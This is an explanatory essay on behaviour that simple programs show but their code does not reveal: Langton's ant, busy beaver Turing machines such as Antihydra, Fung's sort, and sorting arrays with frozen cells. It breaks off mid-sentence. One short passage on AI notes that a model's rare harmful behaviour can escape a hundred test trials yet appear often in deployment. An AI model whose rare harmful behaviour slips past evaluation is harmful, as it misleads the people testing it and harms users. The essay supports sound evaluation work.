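# Abilities nobody specified in simple programs: how they are found and why the code does not show them

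## What it means for a program to do something nobody specified

Langton's ant is a very small computer program and a standard example of a program that does something nobody specified. Its author never wrote the behaviour down, and people found it by running the program and watching. Christopher Langton introduced the ant in 1986 in the field of artificial life, which looks for lifelike behaviour in simple formal systems. The "ant" is a marker on an endless square grid. It sits on one cell and faces north, east, south or west. Every cell is white or black, and two lines fix all that happens:

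- On a white cell, turn right, make the cell black, move forward one cell.
- On a black cell, turn left, make the cell white, move forward one cell.

Suppose the whole grid is white and the ant faces north. The first four cells it meets are white, so it turns right four times, blackens a two-by-two block and returns to its starting cell facing north. That cell is now black, so on the fifth step the ant turns left, whitens it and heads west. It then turns right at each of three more white cells, blackens them and returns to the starting cell. After eight steps, there are six black cells around a white centre, and the pattern looks the same when rotated 180 degrees.

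Etse (2026), in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?*, describes the rest of the run. The rotational symmetry lasts for about 500 steps. The ant's path then looks erratic until about step 10,000, when the ant suddenly starts repeating a cycle of 104 moves without end. Each cycle shifts it two cells horizontally and two vertically, so it moves away diagonally, leaving a patterned strip that people who study the ant call the highway.

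### What has a proof and what does not

Mathematicians can prove one thing about the ant's long-term path, that it never stays inside a finite region. The result goes back to Bunimovich and Troubetzkoy, and *Ants on the highway* (Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao, 2024) gives a short version of the argument. The ant makes a quarter turn at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, the ant also alternates between the two kinds of square. It therefore enters any given cell either always horizontally or always vertically.

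Suppose the ant stayed inside a finite region forever. A finite region allows only finitely many arrangements of colours and ant, so some arrangement would recur. Because the rule is reversible, each arrangement has exactly one predecessor, so the whole path would be a closed loop and the ant would visit every cell on the loop infinitely often. Take the topmost of the rightmost cells on the loop. The cells above it and to its right are off the loop. If the ant enters this corner cell horizontally, it must come from the left and leave upwards or downwards, depending on the colour. The colour flips at every visit, so on one of every two successive visits the ant leaves upwards, off the loop, which is a contradiction. Vertical entry leads to a contradiction in the same way.

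Etse calculates limits on how long the ant can stay in a region. In a connected region of *d* cells it stays at most 2<sup>*d*</sup> steps, because no colouring of the region can occur twice before the ant leaves. In a strip two cells high and *n* cells long the limit is 6(*n* − 1) steps, or 54 steps for a strip of ten columns, and some starting patterns take exactly that long.

Nobody has a comparable proof for the highway. The highway conjecture, which Lutfalla (2025) sets out in *Sideways on the highways*, is that the ant ends up on the same 104-step highway from every finite start, meaning every grid on which all but finitely many cells are white. The all-white grid is settled, because anyone can run the program for some 10,000 steps and check that the same local pattern has come back, shifted, with only white cells ahead of it. Identical surroundings produce identical moves, so the cycle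 must then go on for ever. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes the highway as an observation that no one can now prove, which is too strong for the all-white grid but right about finite starts in general. Runs alone can't prove the conjecture, because there are infinitely many finite starts and each run settles only one.

Gajardo, Moreira and Goles point out in *Complexity of Langton's Ant* (2002) that a proof of the conjecture would let us answer any question about a finite starting pattern. We could run the ant until the highway appears, since everything after that is easy to predict.

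### Specification, code and behaviour

A program's *specification* is what its author says it should do, in words, in tests or in a formal statement. The code is the text the computer executes, and the behaviour is what happens when it does. For the ant, the specification is the pair of lines above. *A274369* (Fröhlich, 2016), an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists the ant's horizontal position after each move and includes a Python program by Andrey Zabolotskiy whose main function is 18 lines long. The program does exactly what the two lines require, and it contains neither the number 104 nor any instruction to travel diagonally.

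Every step along the highway obeys the specification, so the highway is not a bug, which is behaviour that conflicts with the specification. A careful reviewer who compared the Python with the two-line rule would find no errors and would not learn that the highway exists. The rule specifies single steps but not the combined result of thousands of them. Most useful programs have the opposite kind of specification, which fixes a result, such as a list in ascending order, and leaves open much of how the program reaches it. Either kind leaves room for an *unspecified ability*, which is something that a system reliably does, that someone can test, and that its specification does not include.

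Behavior that nobody expected is easy to confuse with behavior that nobody could have derived from the code. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a long review of the idea across the sciences, defines an emergent property by its novelty, meaning that the whole has it and the parts do not. He classes unpredictability and irreducibility as "subjective" characteristics. It is useful to keep those last two apart for the ant as well, because some of its surprises have short derivations. For example, on a grid that began all white, the number of black cells alone determines which way the ant is facing. This is because every right turn adds a black cell and every left turn removes one, so four extra black cells amount to one full turn.

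Generalised ants are a harder case. They use more than two colours, and a string of letters gives the turn for each colour in order. An LLRR ant turns left on the first two colours and right on the other two, and each visit moves a cell on to the next colour. From a blank grid, this ant draws large butterfly shapes that repeatedly become mirror-symmetric. The symmetry is hard to guess from the four letters, but Gale, Propp, Sutherland and Troubetzkoy proved in *Further travels with my ant* (1995) that it must recur when the letters come in runs of even length. Their proof derives the symmetry from the code using little more than a counting argument and the fact that a closed curve has an inside and an outside.

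Nobody has found such a shortcut for the highway. The code and the all-white grid fix every step, so the highway follows from them, but the only known way to derive it is to run the program. Philosophers call this sort of behaviour weakly emergent. (There are questions about the ant on specially prepared infinite grids that no program can answer in every case.) Behaviour can lack a shortcut without being surprising. The colour of a particular cell after 9,000 steps would surprise no one, yet the known way to find it is also to run the program.

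### Measuring a run and disturbing it

Anyone who runs a program to find out what it does has to choose what to measure. An *observable* is a quantity measured at each step of a run. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states from the start of a run to its end, or the sequence of values that an observable takes. OEIS's *Langton's ant walk* lists the number of black cells after each move. This trajectory begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 6, and after step 9,976 it rises by exactly 12 every 104 steps. It follows that each cycle of the highway contains 58 right turns and 46 left turns.

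Whether an observer detects the highway depends on what they record. Someone who recorded only whether the number of black cells was odd or even would miss it. Each move changes the count by one, so the record would alternate between even and odd throughout the symmetric phase, the erratic phase and the highway.

A single trajectory also doesn't show whether the result depends on the particular start. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to a running system, made to see whether and how it still reaches the same end. For example, one might blacken a few cells in the path of an ant that is already on its highway. Since the ant's next move depends only on the present grid and its own position and heading, the disturbed grid is equivalent to a new start, so experiments with random starts test the same thing. Gajardo and colleagues ran the largest set. They filled an 11-by-11 patch at random,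 put the ant in the middle, ran 100,000 steps, and did this at least a hundred million times. Every run reached a highway with a period of 104. But the length of the erratic phase before the highway varied widely. In starts with just one black cell near the ant, it mostly lasted between 1,000 and 100,000 steps.

If more than about three in a hundred million random 11-by-11 patches led to a different ending, the hundred million runs would very probably have found one. This is strong evidence about random patches of that size, but it does not carry over to larger or specially built ones. Gajardo and colleagues think the ant just might have other endings, too rare for anyone to have seen.

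Related ants give grounds for their caution. The LLLR ant was thought to always end on the same highway, with a period of 52 steps. Lutfalla (2025), in *The LLLR generalised Langton's ant*, reports 288,358,500 random starts, of which 99.88% ended there. The other 0.12% ended on a second highway, three times as long and more complicated. Someone who tried a hundred random starts would have had roughly an 89% chance of seeing only the first. Lutfalla also constructed finite starts from which the LLRRRL ant never settles on a highway, but keeps going round an ever larger rectangle. A general conjecture that all such ants end on highways is therefore false, and if the original ant always does, the reason must be more specific than its being a simple turning rule on a grid.

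Before crediting a system with an ability, we also need a *null model*, a version of the system without that ability, which shows how much of the measured effect appears anyway. For the ant, one null model is a marker that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to turn left or right. This marker also leaves every finite region eventually, with probability 1. So the ant's escape from every finite region, though it took a clever proof to establish, is not evidence of anything special in its behaviour. Distance over a long run is a better test, since in a million steps the coin-tosser typically ends up about 1,000 cells away, while an ant on the highway covers about 27,000. Repetition is a better test still. An ant on the highway repeats the same sequence of 104 turns, while the chance that 104 coin tosses exactly repeat the previous 104 is about one in 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>.

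### Patterns, abilities and goals

People who watch the ant readily say that it "finds" its highway, or even that it was "looking for" the highway. These descriptions combine three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a program produces a surprising pattern, a regularity that someone notices in its trajectory. The highway on the all-white grid is an example, and a single run is enough to establish it.

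Calling something an ability means claiming that the system reaches the result under varied conditions, and only perturbations can show that. The random starts suggest that the ant has the ability to build a highway. It does so reliably, there is a test for it, and the specification does not include it. The definition does not require an ability to be useful, so the highway counts even though it is of no use to anyone. Adding that requirement would be a mistake, because people would then have to decide what a behaviour is good for before they could record that it happens.

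To have a goal, a system must also reach the result because of what the result is. A heater with a thermostat does this in a modest way. When someone turns the dial from 18 to 21 degrees, the heater changes when it switches on and off so that the room reaches 21. The ant has nothing that corresponds to the dial. Its next move depends on its heading and the colour of one cell, and nothing in the system registers whether a highway is near or whether the last thousand steps brought one closer. A simpler explanation of why the highway comes last is that the erratic phase keeps rearranging the cells around the ant until the highway pattern happens to turn up with clear ground ahead, and the pattern then perpetuates itself. *Langton's Ant from the Ant's referential* (2017) similarly suggests that the highway is an attractor, a condition that a system settles into from many different starts. A marble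 in a bowl also settles at the bottom wherever it is released, and hardly anyone would say that it wants to be there. Reaching the same end from many starts is therefore good evidence of an ability but weak evidence of a goal. Researchers have proposed formal tests for goals.

This matters for artificial intelligence because people decide what a system is safe to do from what they believe it can do. The developers of a large AI model write the code that trains it, but they learn much of what the trained model can do only afterwards, by testing it. For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, came to light while the company was evaluating an unreleased model. OpenAI was testing for mathematical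 skill, but it learned only from the test how far that skill went. Rare behaviour is harder to catch. If a model did something harmful as rarely as the LLLR ant takes its second highway, a hundred trials would most likely miss it, but a million uses would produce it about 1,200 times.

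## Small Turing machines: why the code does not settle the behaviour

The highway of Langton's ant follows from two lines of rules, but the only known way to derive it is to run them. Mathematicians have proved that no method of reading code works for every program, though a better method might still make running some programs unnecessary. Turing machines are a very simple model of a computer, and there are tiny ones whose behaviour nobody has managed to work out.

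### A head, a tape and a table

Alan Turing described his machines in 1936. Each has an endless tape of cells and a head that sits on one cell at a time. In the simplest version every cell holds a 0 or a 1. The machine is always in one of a few states, labelled A, B, C and so on, and a table gives an instruction for each combination of state and symbol. Here is the table of a machine with five states:

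| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | halt | 0LA |

The entry 1RB means "write 1, move one cell right, go to state B". The machine starts in state A on a blank tape, which holds only 0s. It writes three 1s while moving right through states B and C into D, then writes a fourth 1 and turns back. After 15 steps there are six 1s in a row, the head is just to the left of them, and the machine is in state A again.

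Turing machines are slow and awkward to program, but with enough tape and time they can compute anything that an ordinary programming language can. A limit on what people can find out about Turing machines therefore applies to programs in general.

### No general method of reading code

The simplest question about a program is whether it ever stops. Suppose a program called HALTS could take the code of any program *p* and any input *x*, and always correctly output "yes" if *p* stops on *x* and "no" if it doesn't. We could then write a second program, CONTRARY, which takes the code of a program *p* and runs HALTS to find out whether *p* stops when given its own code as input. CONTRARY loops forever if HALTS outputs "yes" and stops if HALTS outputs "no".

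If CONTRARY stops when run on its own code, HALTS must have output "no", which was wrong. If it loops forever, HALTS must have output "yes", which was also wrong. So HALTS cannot exist. Computer scientists call the halting problem *undecidable*, meaning no program gets the answer right in every case. The problem is still undecidable when restricted to blank tapes, because a programmer can always add instructions that write the input on the tape first.

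Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that almost every other question about what programs compute is undecidable too. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Suppose the property is "sorts every list correctly". Bubble sort, a standard textbook method, has this property, and a program that loops forever on every input lacks it. Given any program *p* and input *x*, we write a new program *T* that takes a list, runs *p* on *x*, discards the result and then bubble sorts the list. If *p* stops on *x*, *T* sorts every list. If *p* never stops, *T* never reaches the sorting step and outputs nothing. A method that could always tell from the code whether *T* sorts could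 therefore always tell whether *p* stops on *x*, which is impossible. The same argument works for any property that the endless loop lacks and some other program has. If the endless loop has the property, we apply the argument to the property's opposite.

Rice's theorem covers much of what people mean by an ability, such as whether a program can translate a sentence or whether it ever outputs a particular password. It does not cover the program's text or its running time. Whether a program has fewer than 20 lines is decidable by counting them, and whether it runs for more than 1,000 steps on a given input is decidable by running it for that long.

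### The five-state busy beaver

Neither proof shows how large a program must be before its behaviour is hard to work out from its code. The busy beaver game, which Tibor Radó invented in 1962, is a way to measure this. S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols can take, starting on a blank tape, and still halt.

If a program could compute S(*n*) for every *n*, we could use it to solve the halting problem. We would run an *n*-state machine for S(*n*) steps, and if it was still going, it would never halt. No program can solve the halting problem, so no program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. People can still work out individual values, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

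Experts have been too pessimistic about this before. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for four states seemed "entirely hopeless", and Allen Brady published the answer twenty years later. In 1990, Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five states. By then, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the machine in the table above, which halts after 47,176,870 steps. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) prove that no halting five-state machine runs longer.

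The table gives little hint of that number, but the run has a simple structure. The machine keeps returning to the arrangement it reaches after 15 steps, an unbroken row of 1s with the head just to the left in state A. Only the length *n* of the row changes. If *n* is divisible by 3, the next row has (5*n* + 18)/3 cells. If division by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, the next row has (5*n* + 22)/3 cells. If it leaves 2, the machine halts. Starting from a blank tape, the lengths are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284, and the last leaves a remainder of 2. The whole run of more than 47 million steps can be described by 15 rounds of arithmetic, but the division by 3 does not appear in any of the table's ten entries.

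Proving that this machine holds the record meant showing that every other five-state machine either halts no later or never halts. Each of the ten table entries can be filled in 21 ways, which gives about 16.7 trillion tables. To avoid checking most of them, the collaborators used a method of Brady's: they ran a machine with an empty table and filled in each entry only when the machine reached it, which avoided listing variants that differ only in unused entries. This left 181,385,789 machines.

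They wrote *deciders* for these. Each decider is a program that settles whether the machines in some family halt and leaves the rest undecided. Most deciders prove that a machine runs forever by finding a set of situations that includes the start but no halting situation, and that no step leads out of. For example, a machine whose first instruction is "write 0, move right, stay in state A" will repeat that instruction forever if it starts on a blank tape.

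No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so they needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, which would take about 10<sup>35</sup> years at a billion steps per second. Running the program and watching it, as in the first section, would not have revealed this pattern, so discovering it took mathematics.

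Most of the people who did this work had no academic post. Tristan Stérin set up the website bbchallenge.org in 2022, and hundreds of people joined, some under pseudonyms. In 2024 one of them, known only as mxdys, released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. Brady's four-state proof had relied partly on his own judgement, because he examined printouts until he had determined the remaining cases "to the author's satisfaction". A sceptic doesn't have to rely on anyone's judgement in that way to accept the Coq proof. If they trust Coq itself, they only have to read a 121-line file containing the statement and its definitions.

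### Antihydra

With six states, the difficulty changes in kind. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* describes a machine that mxdys singled out in June 2024. Its whole program is this, with the states now running across the top:

| State | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 0 | 1RB | 0LC | 1LD | 1LA | 1LF | halt |
| Reads 1 | 1RA | 1LE | 1LC | 0LB | 1RE | 0RA |

Soon afterwards another contributor, Racheline, found the rule that the run follows. The tape repeatedly comes to hold two rows of 1s with a single 0 between them. The right-hand row stores a number and the left-hand row works as a counter. If we add 4 to the number on the right, the rule becomes very short. Start at 8 and keep replacing *n* by the integer part of 3*n*/2. Whenever *n* is even, add 2 to the counter, and whenever *n* is odd, subtract 1. The counter starts at 0, and the machine halts if it ever reaches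 −1. These are the first ten terms:

| Term | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 | 303 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 |

So Antihydra halts if the sequence ever reaches a point where more than twice as many terms have been odd as even. Seven of the first ten terms are even, which leaves the counter at 11, far from halting. Whether it ever halts is a question about divisibility, because a term begins a run of at least *k* odd terms exactly when it is one more than a multiple of 2<sup>*k*</sup>. For the counter to drop straight from 11 to −1, the next twelve terms would all have to be odd, so the first of them would have to be one more than a multiple of 4,096.

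Nobody knows how to rule out such runs of bad luck. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz problem, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. Mathematicians have tried for decades to prove that repeating this always leads to 1. BusyBeaverWiki also links Antihydra to an old open problem from Kurt Mahler about the powers of 3/2.

Almost everyone who has looked at Antihydra nonetheless expects it to run forever. If each term were odd or even at random, like a fair coin flip, the counter would rise by half a point per term on average. Let *P*(*n*) be the chance that a counter at *n* ever falls to −1. The next term would move it to *n* + 2 or *n* − 1 with equal chance, so *P*(*n*) is the average of *P*(*n* + 2) and *P*(*n* − 1). Since *P*(−1) = 1 and *P*(*n*) approaches 0 as *n* grows, *P*(*n*) = 0.618...<sup>*n*+1</sup>, where 0.618... is (√5 − 1)/2. After ten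 terms, with the counter at 11, the chance would be about 0.3%. BusyBeaverWiki reports simulations of 2<sup>38</sup> terms, about 275 billion, after which the counter was above 137 billion. The chance of it ever falling to −1 from there would be less than one in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

But the rule fixes every term, and nobody has proved that the terms behave like coin tosses in the respect that matters. Blanchard and colleagues use John Conway's word "probviously", from "probably" and "obviously", for such cases. They also warn that poor probability models can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when someone has proved that it won't.

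Even someone who reads Antihydra's six states perfectly is left with an open problem in number theory. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists about twenty such machines, called Cryptids, whose halting depends on a mathematical question that looks hard. As of 30 October 2026, mxdys's list had 608 undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once.

*At the Limits of Computability* (2026) uses the word Cryptid more loosely, for any undecided machine whose run has an exact and compact mathematical description. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), a system built on Google's Gemini model found and formally proved such descriptions for 11 previously undocumented six-state machines. Nobody yet knows whether any of the 11 halts, so even an exact description of what a program does at every stage can leave open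 whether it ever stops.

### Irreducibility and weak emergence

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who studied large numbers of very simple programs in the 1980s, introduced the term *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if finding its outcome always takes about as much work as running every step, or more. Wolfram holds that such processes are common, though for most individual cases the only evidence is that nobody has found a shortcut.

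By this standard the five-state champion is quite reducible, since 15 rounds of arithmetic replace 47 million steps. Antihydra also has shortcuts. A term can be written as 2<sup>*t*</sup>*q* + *r*, where *r* is the remainder after division by 2<sup>*t*</sup>. After *t* rounds it has become 3<sup>*t*</sup>*q* plus whatever *r* has become, so a program can follow the small number *r* and update the large part with one multiplication. Greg Kuperberg has written a simulator that works this way, which speeds up any finite stretch of the run but does not settle what happens over the whole infinite run. Conversely, nobody has a shortcut for the ant's erratic phase, yet a short proof shows that the ant must leave every finite region.

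In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau based a definition of emergence on the same idea. A large-scale feature of a system is *weakly emergent* if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but only by simulating the system. A strongly emergent feature would not follow from the parts at all.

The Game of Life, which Conway devised in 1970, is the usual example. It runs on a square grid of live and dead cells, each with eight neighbours. At every tick, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next tick. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four ticks, shifted one cell diagonally. Anyone can check this by drawing the four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 ticks before it settles into still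 and blinking pieces, with several gliders flying away. The only known way to get that number from the rule is to run it. People have also built working computers inside the Game of Life, so no program can decide for every pattern whether it will eventually die out.

Bedau's definition of emergence requires that no shortcut exist, which is a stronger condition than nobody knowing one. The R-pentomino and the ant's highway therefore count as emergent only provisionally. The definition also does not capture everything people mean by emergence. McKenzie's own criterion is novelty, and he notes that nobody has established that irreducibility is either necessary or sufficient for it.

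### What the theorems leave possible

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly predicts what every program will do. It still allows a proof about a particular program, or a checker that can output "don't know", as the five-state deciders can. Although the halting problem is undecidable, the bbchallenge collaborators settled it for every five-state machine.

Questions that look hopeless can also be settled. Programmers have built a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. For years nobody could tell whether it would halt. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof consists of roughly 17 million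 lines for Lean, a proof checker like Coq, and the organisation that develops Lean ran the check and declared "full confidence" in the result. If the proof is correct, the 744-state machine runs forever.

A proof about a particular program is not always available, however. One 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts. But by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, if ZF is consistent, its consistency cannot be proved from its own axioms, so no proof from those axioms can show that the machine never halts. Such a program is unlikely to turn up by accident in everyday software.

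Real computers, unlike Turing machines, have finite memory, so the counting argument that limits how long Langton's ant can stay in a finite region applies to them too. A closed system with *k* bits of memory that is still running after 2<sup>*k*</sup> steps will never halt, so halting is decidable in principle for every real computer. This rarely helps in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2466</sup> possible states.

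Programmers who want certainty about a particular piece of software write it so that a proof is feasible. Microsoft first developed Lean for checking software, and mathematicians took it up later. In 2009 a group in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its formal specification requires. Such proofs are laborious, but Rice's theorem does not rule them out.

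### A sort that looks backwards

Code can also mislead a reader without being hard to analyse. Fung (2021), in *Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?*, presents four lines of code that sort an array *A* of *n* numbers into increasing order. In slightly plainer wording, they are:

```
for each position i from 1 to n:
    for each position j from 1 to n:
        if A[i] < A[j]:
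            exchange A[i] and A[j]
```

The program sorts numbers from smallest to largest, although its inequality looks the wrong way round. It swaps the numbers at positions *i* and *j* when the one at *i* is smaller, which seems bound to put large numbers first. Fung found it while making up wrong sorting algorithms, and in an online *Addendum to "Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?"* he admits that he too expected a different result. He had pictured *i* to the left of *j*, but *j* runs over the whole array and is often on the left.

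With the array 2, 3, 1 the program makes four swaps:

| Round | Swap because | Array afterwards | Pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 2, 3, 1 | 2 |
| *i* = 1 | 2 < 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 3 |
| *i* = 2 | 2 < 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2 |
| *i* = 3 | 1 < 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1 |
| *i* = 3 | 2 < 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |

The first swap puts the array exactly backwards and the second restores the original order. Only then does the program start to make progress.

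Fung proves that the program always works by showing that after round *i* the first *i* numbers are in order and the last of them is the largest in the whole array. This is true after round 1, which moves the largest number to the front. In the next round, the program compares the number at position *i* + 1 with each of the sorted numbers to its left, starting at position 1. It passes over those that are no larger. When it reaches a larger number, it swaps the two, which puts the smaller one in its sorted place and the larger one at position *i* + 1. It then swaps that number with the next larger one, and so on until the largest number is at position *i* + 1. The remaining comparisons change nothing, because no number in the array is larger. The claim therefore holds after round *i* + 1 too, and after round *n* the whole array is in order.

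From the second round on, this is insertion sort, the method many people use to arrange a hand of cards. The code looks wrong, but a page of argument shows that it is correct. No argument has yet settled what Antihydra does, although its table looks simple.

### Questions nobody has asked

Fung's theorem covers only the final array. Someone who knew only the theorem would not know that the program can make the array less sorted before sorting it, or that it puts the sorted array 1, 2, 3, 4 out of order and then sorts it again, using six swaps in total. These facts are not hard to derive. Fung proves that every swap in the first round adds exactly one out-of-order pair and every later swap removes exactly one. But to do this he had to think of counting out-of-order pairs during the run, which isn't necessary to prove that the program sorts.

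This is a separate reason why the code does not show what a program can do. People know what they want to find out about Antihydra but cannot derive the answer, whereas anyone who thinks to ask the question about Fung's sort can easily answer it. A perfect oracle for yes-or-no questions about programs, which the halting problem rules out, would settle Antihydra, but it would not help with cases like Fung's sort because it could not identify the questions worth asking.

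Verified software has the same gap. The original seL4 proof covers what the kernel does but not how long its operations take, and an attacker can sometimes learn secrets from timing alone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* makes the related point that Lean can confirm a proof of the claim at the top of a file, but people have to check for themselves that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis.

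People can overlook questions even about old, well-understood programs. The usual correctness proof for bubble sort assumes that every swap succeeds, so it does not cover what happens when some elements cannot move. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2024) tests that case.

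## Sorting arrays with broken cells: the test for getting round an obstacle

Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Michael Levin ran three introductory sorting methods on arrays with some broken elements and measured what the other elements did. Levin is a biologist at Tufts University, and the experiment is as much about embryos as about code. If the features of a tadpole's face start out scrambled, they still move to the correct places as it turns into a frog. It is hard to find out how the cells do this, because they are so complicated that an undiscovered mechanism might always be responsible. A short sorting program has no hidden mechanisms. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (listed in The Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers* as a 2024 article in *Adaptive Behavior*), the array stands for the body from head to tail, and each number is an organ with a proper place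 along it.

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin take their idea of intelligence from the psychologist William James, who looked for the ability to reach the same end by different means. In his example, two magnets separated by a piece of wood press against it and never go round it, whereas a person will move away from a goal for a while to get past a wall. They call such a retreat *delayed gratification*, and they tested whether sorting arrays show it when some elements don't work.

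### Numbers that move themselves

In an ordinary sorting program, one procedure reads the array and makes every swap. In *cell-view sorting*, each number, or cell, has its own copy of a rule, and all the cells run at once. The authors wrote three versions:

- In bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own number is smaller, or with its right neighbour if its own number is larger.
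- In insertion sort, a cell can read everything to its left but can swap only with its left neighbour. It does this if the cells to its left are in order and its own number is smaller than the neighbour's.
- In selection sort, a cell has a target position, at first the left end of the array. If its number is smaller than the one at the target, the two cells swap, however far apart they are. If the number at the target is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

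The bubble rule is short. *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, a web demonstration by someone outside the group, implements it with two comparisons.

Under the selection rule, every cell in the array 3, 2, 1 starts with the first position as its target. Suppose the 2 acts first. It is smaller than the 3, so they swap, which gives 2, 3, 1. Then the 1 swaps with the 2, which gives 1, 3, 2. The 2's target now holds the smaller 1, so the 2 moves its target to the middle and swaps with the 3. This takes three swaps, although swapping the 3 and the 1 at the start would have sorted the array in one.

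Each experiment used 100 numbers in random order and was run 100 times. With no broken cells, all three versions sorted the array completely. Bubble sort took 2,448.8 swaps on average and insertion sort 2,482.8, and neither differed significantly from its traditional counterpart. Both averages are close to the 2,475 expected of a program that only swaps neighbours that are out of order. Each such swap removes exactly one out-of-order pair, so the program needs as many swaps as there are out-of-order pairs at the start. Fung counted these pairs in his backwards-looking sort. An array of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, and in a random order half of them are out of order on average. Selection sort took 1,095.5 swaps on average, about 11 times as many as the traditional version, which never needs more than 99.

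The paper also reports that when comparisons count as steps too, the cell-view versions of bubble and insertion sort take fewer steps than the traditional ones, by factors of 1.5 and 2.03, while selection sort's total is higher by a factor of 1.17. It suggests that the savings arise because cells stop comparing once they are in place. The insertion figure is hard to accept. A textbook insertion sort of 100 random numbers takes about 2,570 comparisons and 2,475 swaps, or 5,045 steps. A cell has to make at least one comparison before each swap, so the cell-view version needs at least 4,950 steps on average. Its total could be half the traditional one only if the count left out many of the cells' comparisons, or if the traditional program made far more comparisons than it needed.

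### Two kinds of damage and three scores

A *frozen cell* is one that does not move when its rule requires it to. The experiment used two kinds. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can swap with it. An immovable one never changes place.

The *monotonicity error* is the count of cells that hold a smaller number than the cell immediately to their left. *Sortedness* is the percentage of cells that hold a larger number than the cell to their left, with the first cell always counted as in order. When no number occurs twice, sortedness is 100% minus the percentage of cells in error, so the two scores give the same information. An array of 100 numbers with two errors is 98% sorted, and a randomly ordered array is about 50% sorted.

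The score for delayed gratification applies when sortedness falls from a peak and then rises again:

*D* = (rise − fall) / fall

For example, a fall of 10 percentage points followed by a rise of 15 scores 0.5. One of the paper's figure captions leaves out the subtraction, and this omission would add 1 to every score. The formula covers a single retreat, and the paper does not explain how to combine the scores when a run has many.

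### Errors that a calculation predicts

An immovable frozen cell cuts a bubble array in two, since bubble cells can swap only with their neighbours and none of them can get past it. The numbers on each side sort themselves separately. This is enough to calculate the average error. (The paper does not make this calculation or the ones that follow, which use only its printed rules and its reported averages.)

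Suppose the frozen cell is in position *k*. Once the cells on its left are in order, the largest of them is next to it. The frozen cell is in order with that neighbour only if it holds the largest of the first *k* numbers, which has probability 1/*k*. If the frozen cell is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions, the average of 1/*k* is *H*<sub>100</sub>/100, where *H*<sub>100</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/100 ≈ 5.19. So the chance of an error on the left is about 0.948. The chance is the same on the right, so the expected total is 2(1 − *H*<sub>100</sub>/100), or about 1.90 errors, compared with 1.91 in the experiment.

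Selection cells can jump over an obstacle, so the working cells should all end up in the right order relative to one another, with the frozen cell somewhere among them. If its number is too small for its place, it is smaller than its left neighbour. If its number is too large, its right neighbour is smaller than it is. Either way there is exactly one error, unless the frozen cell happened to be in its correct place all along, which has a chance of 1 in 100. The same reasoning works for two or three frozen cells, with a small correction for frozen cells that are next to each other:

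| Immovable frozen cells | Bubble, calculated | Bubble, reported | Selection, calculated | Selection, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 3.72 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 5.35 | 5.37 | 2.94 | 2.91 |

Anyone could have worked out these six averages before the first run, but only if they had thought to ask what happens when a cell cannot move. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin would probably not object, since they write that everything in their arrays follows from the rules and that people can explain such behaviour after observing it.

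The results for movable frozen cells are more puzzling. In a bubble array, either of two neighbours can start the swap that puts them in order. The array can therefore come to rest with an error only where two frozen cells are side by side, and three frozen cells can have at most two such places. In a selection array, a cell moves its target only past smaller numbers, and later swaps only bring still smaller ones into those places. So when a working cell comes to rest, everything on its left is smaller, and only frozen cells can be in error. Four of the six reported averages go above these limits:

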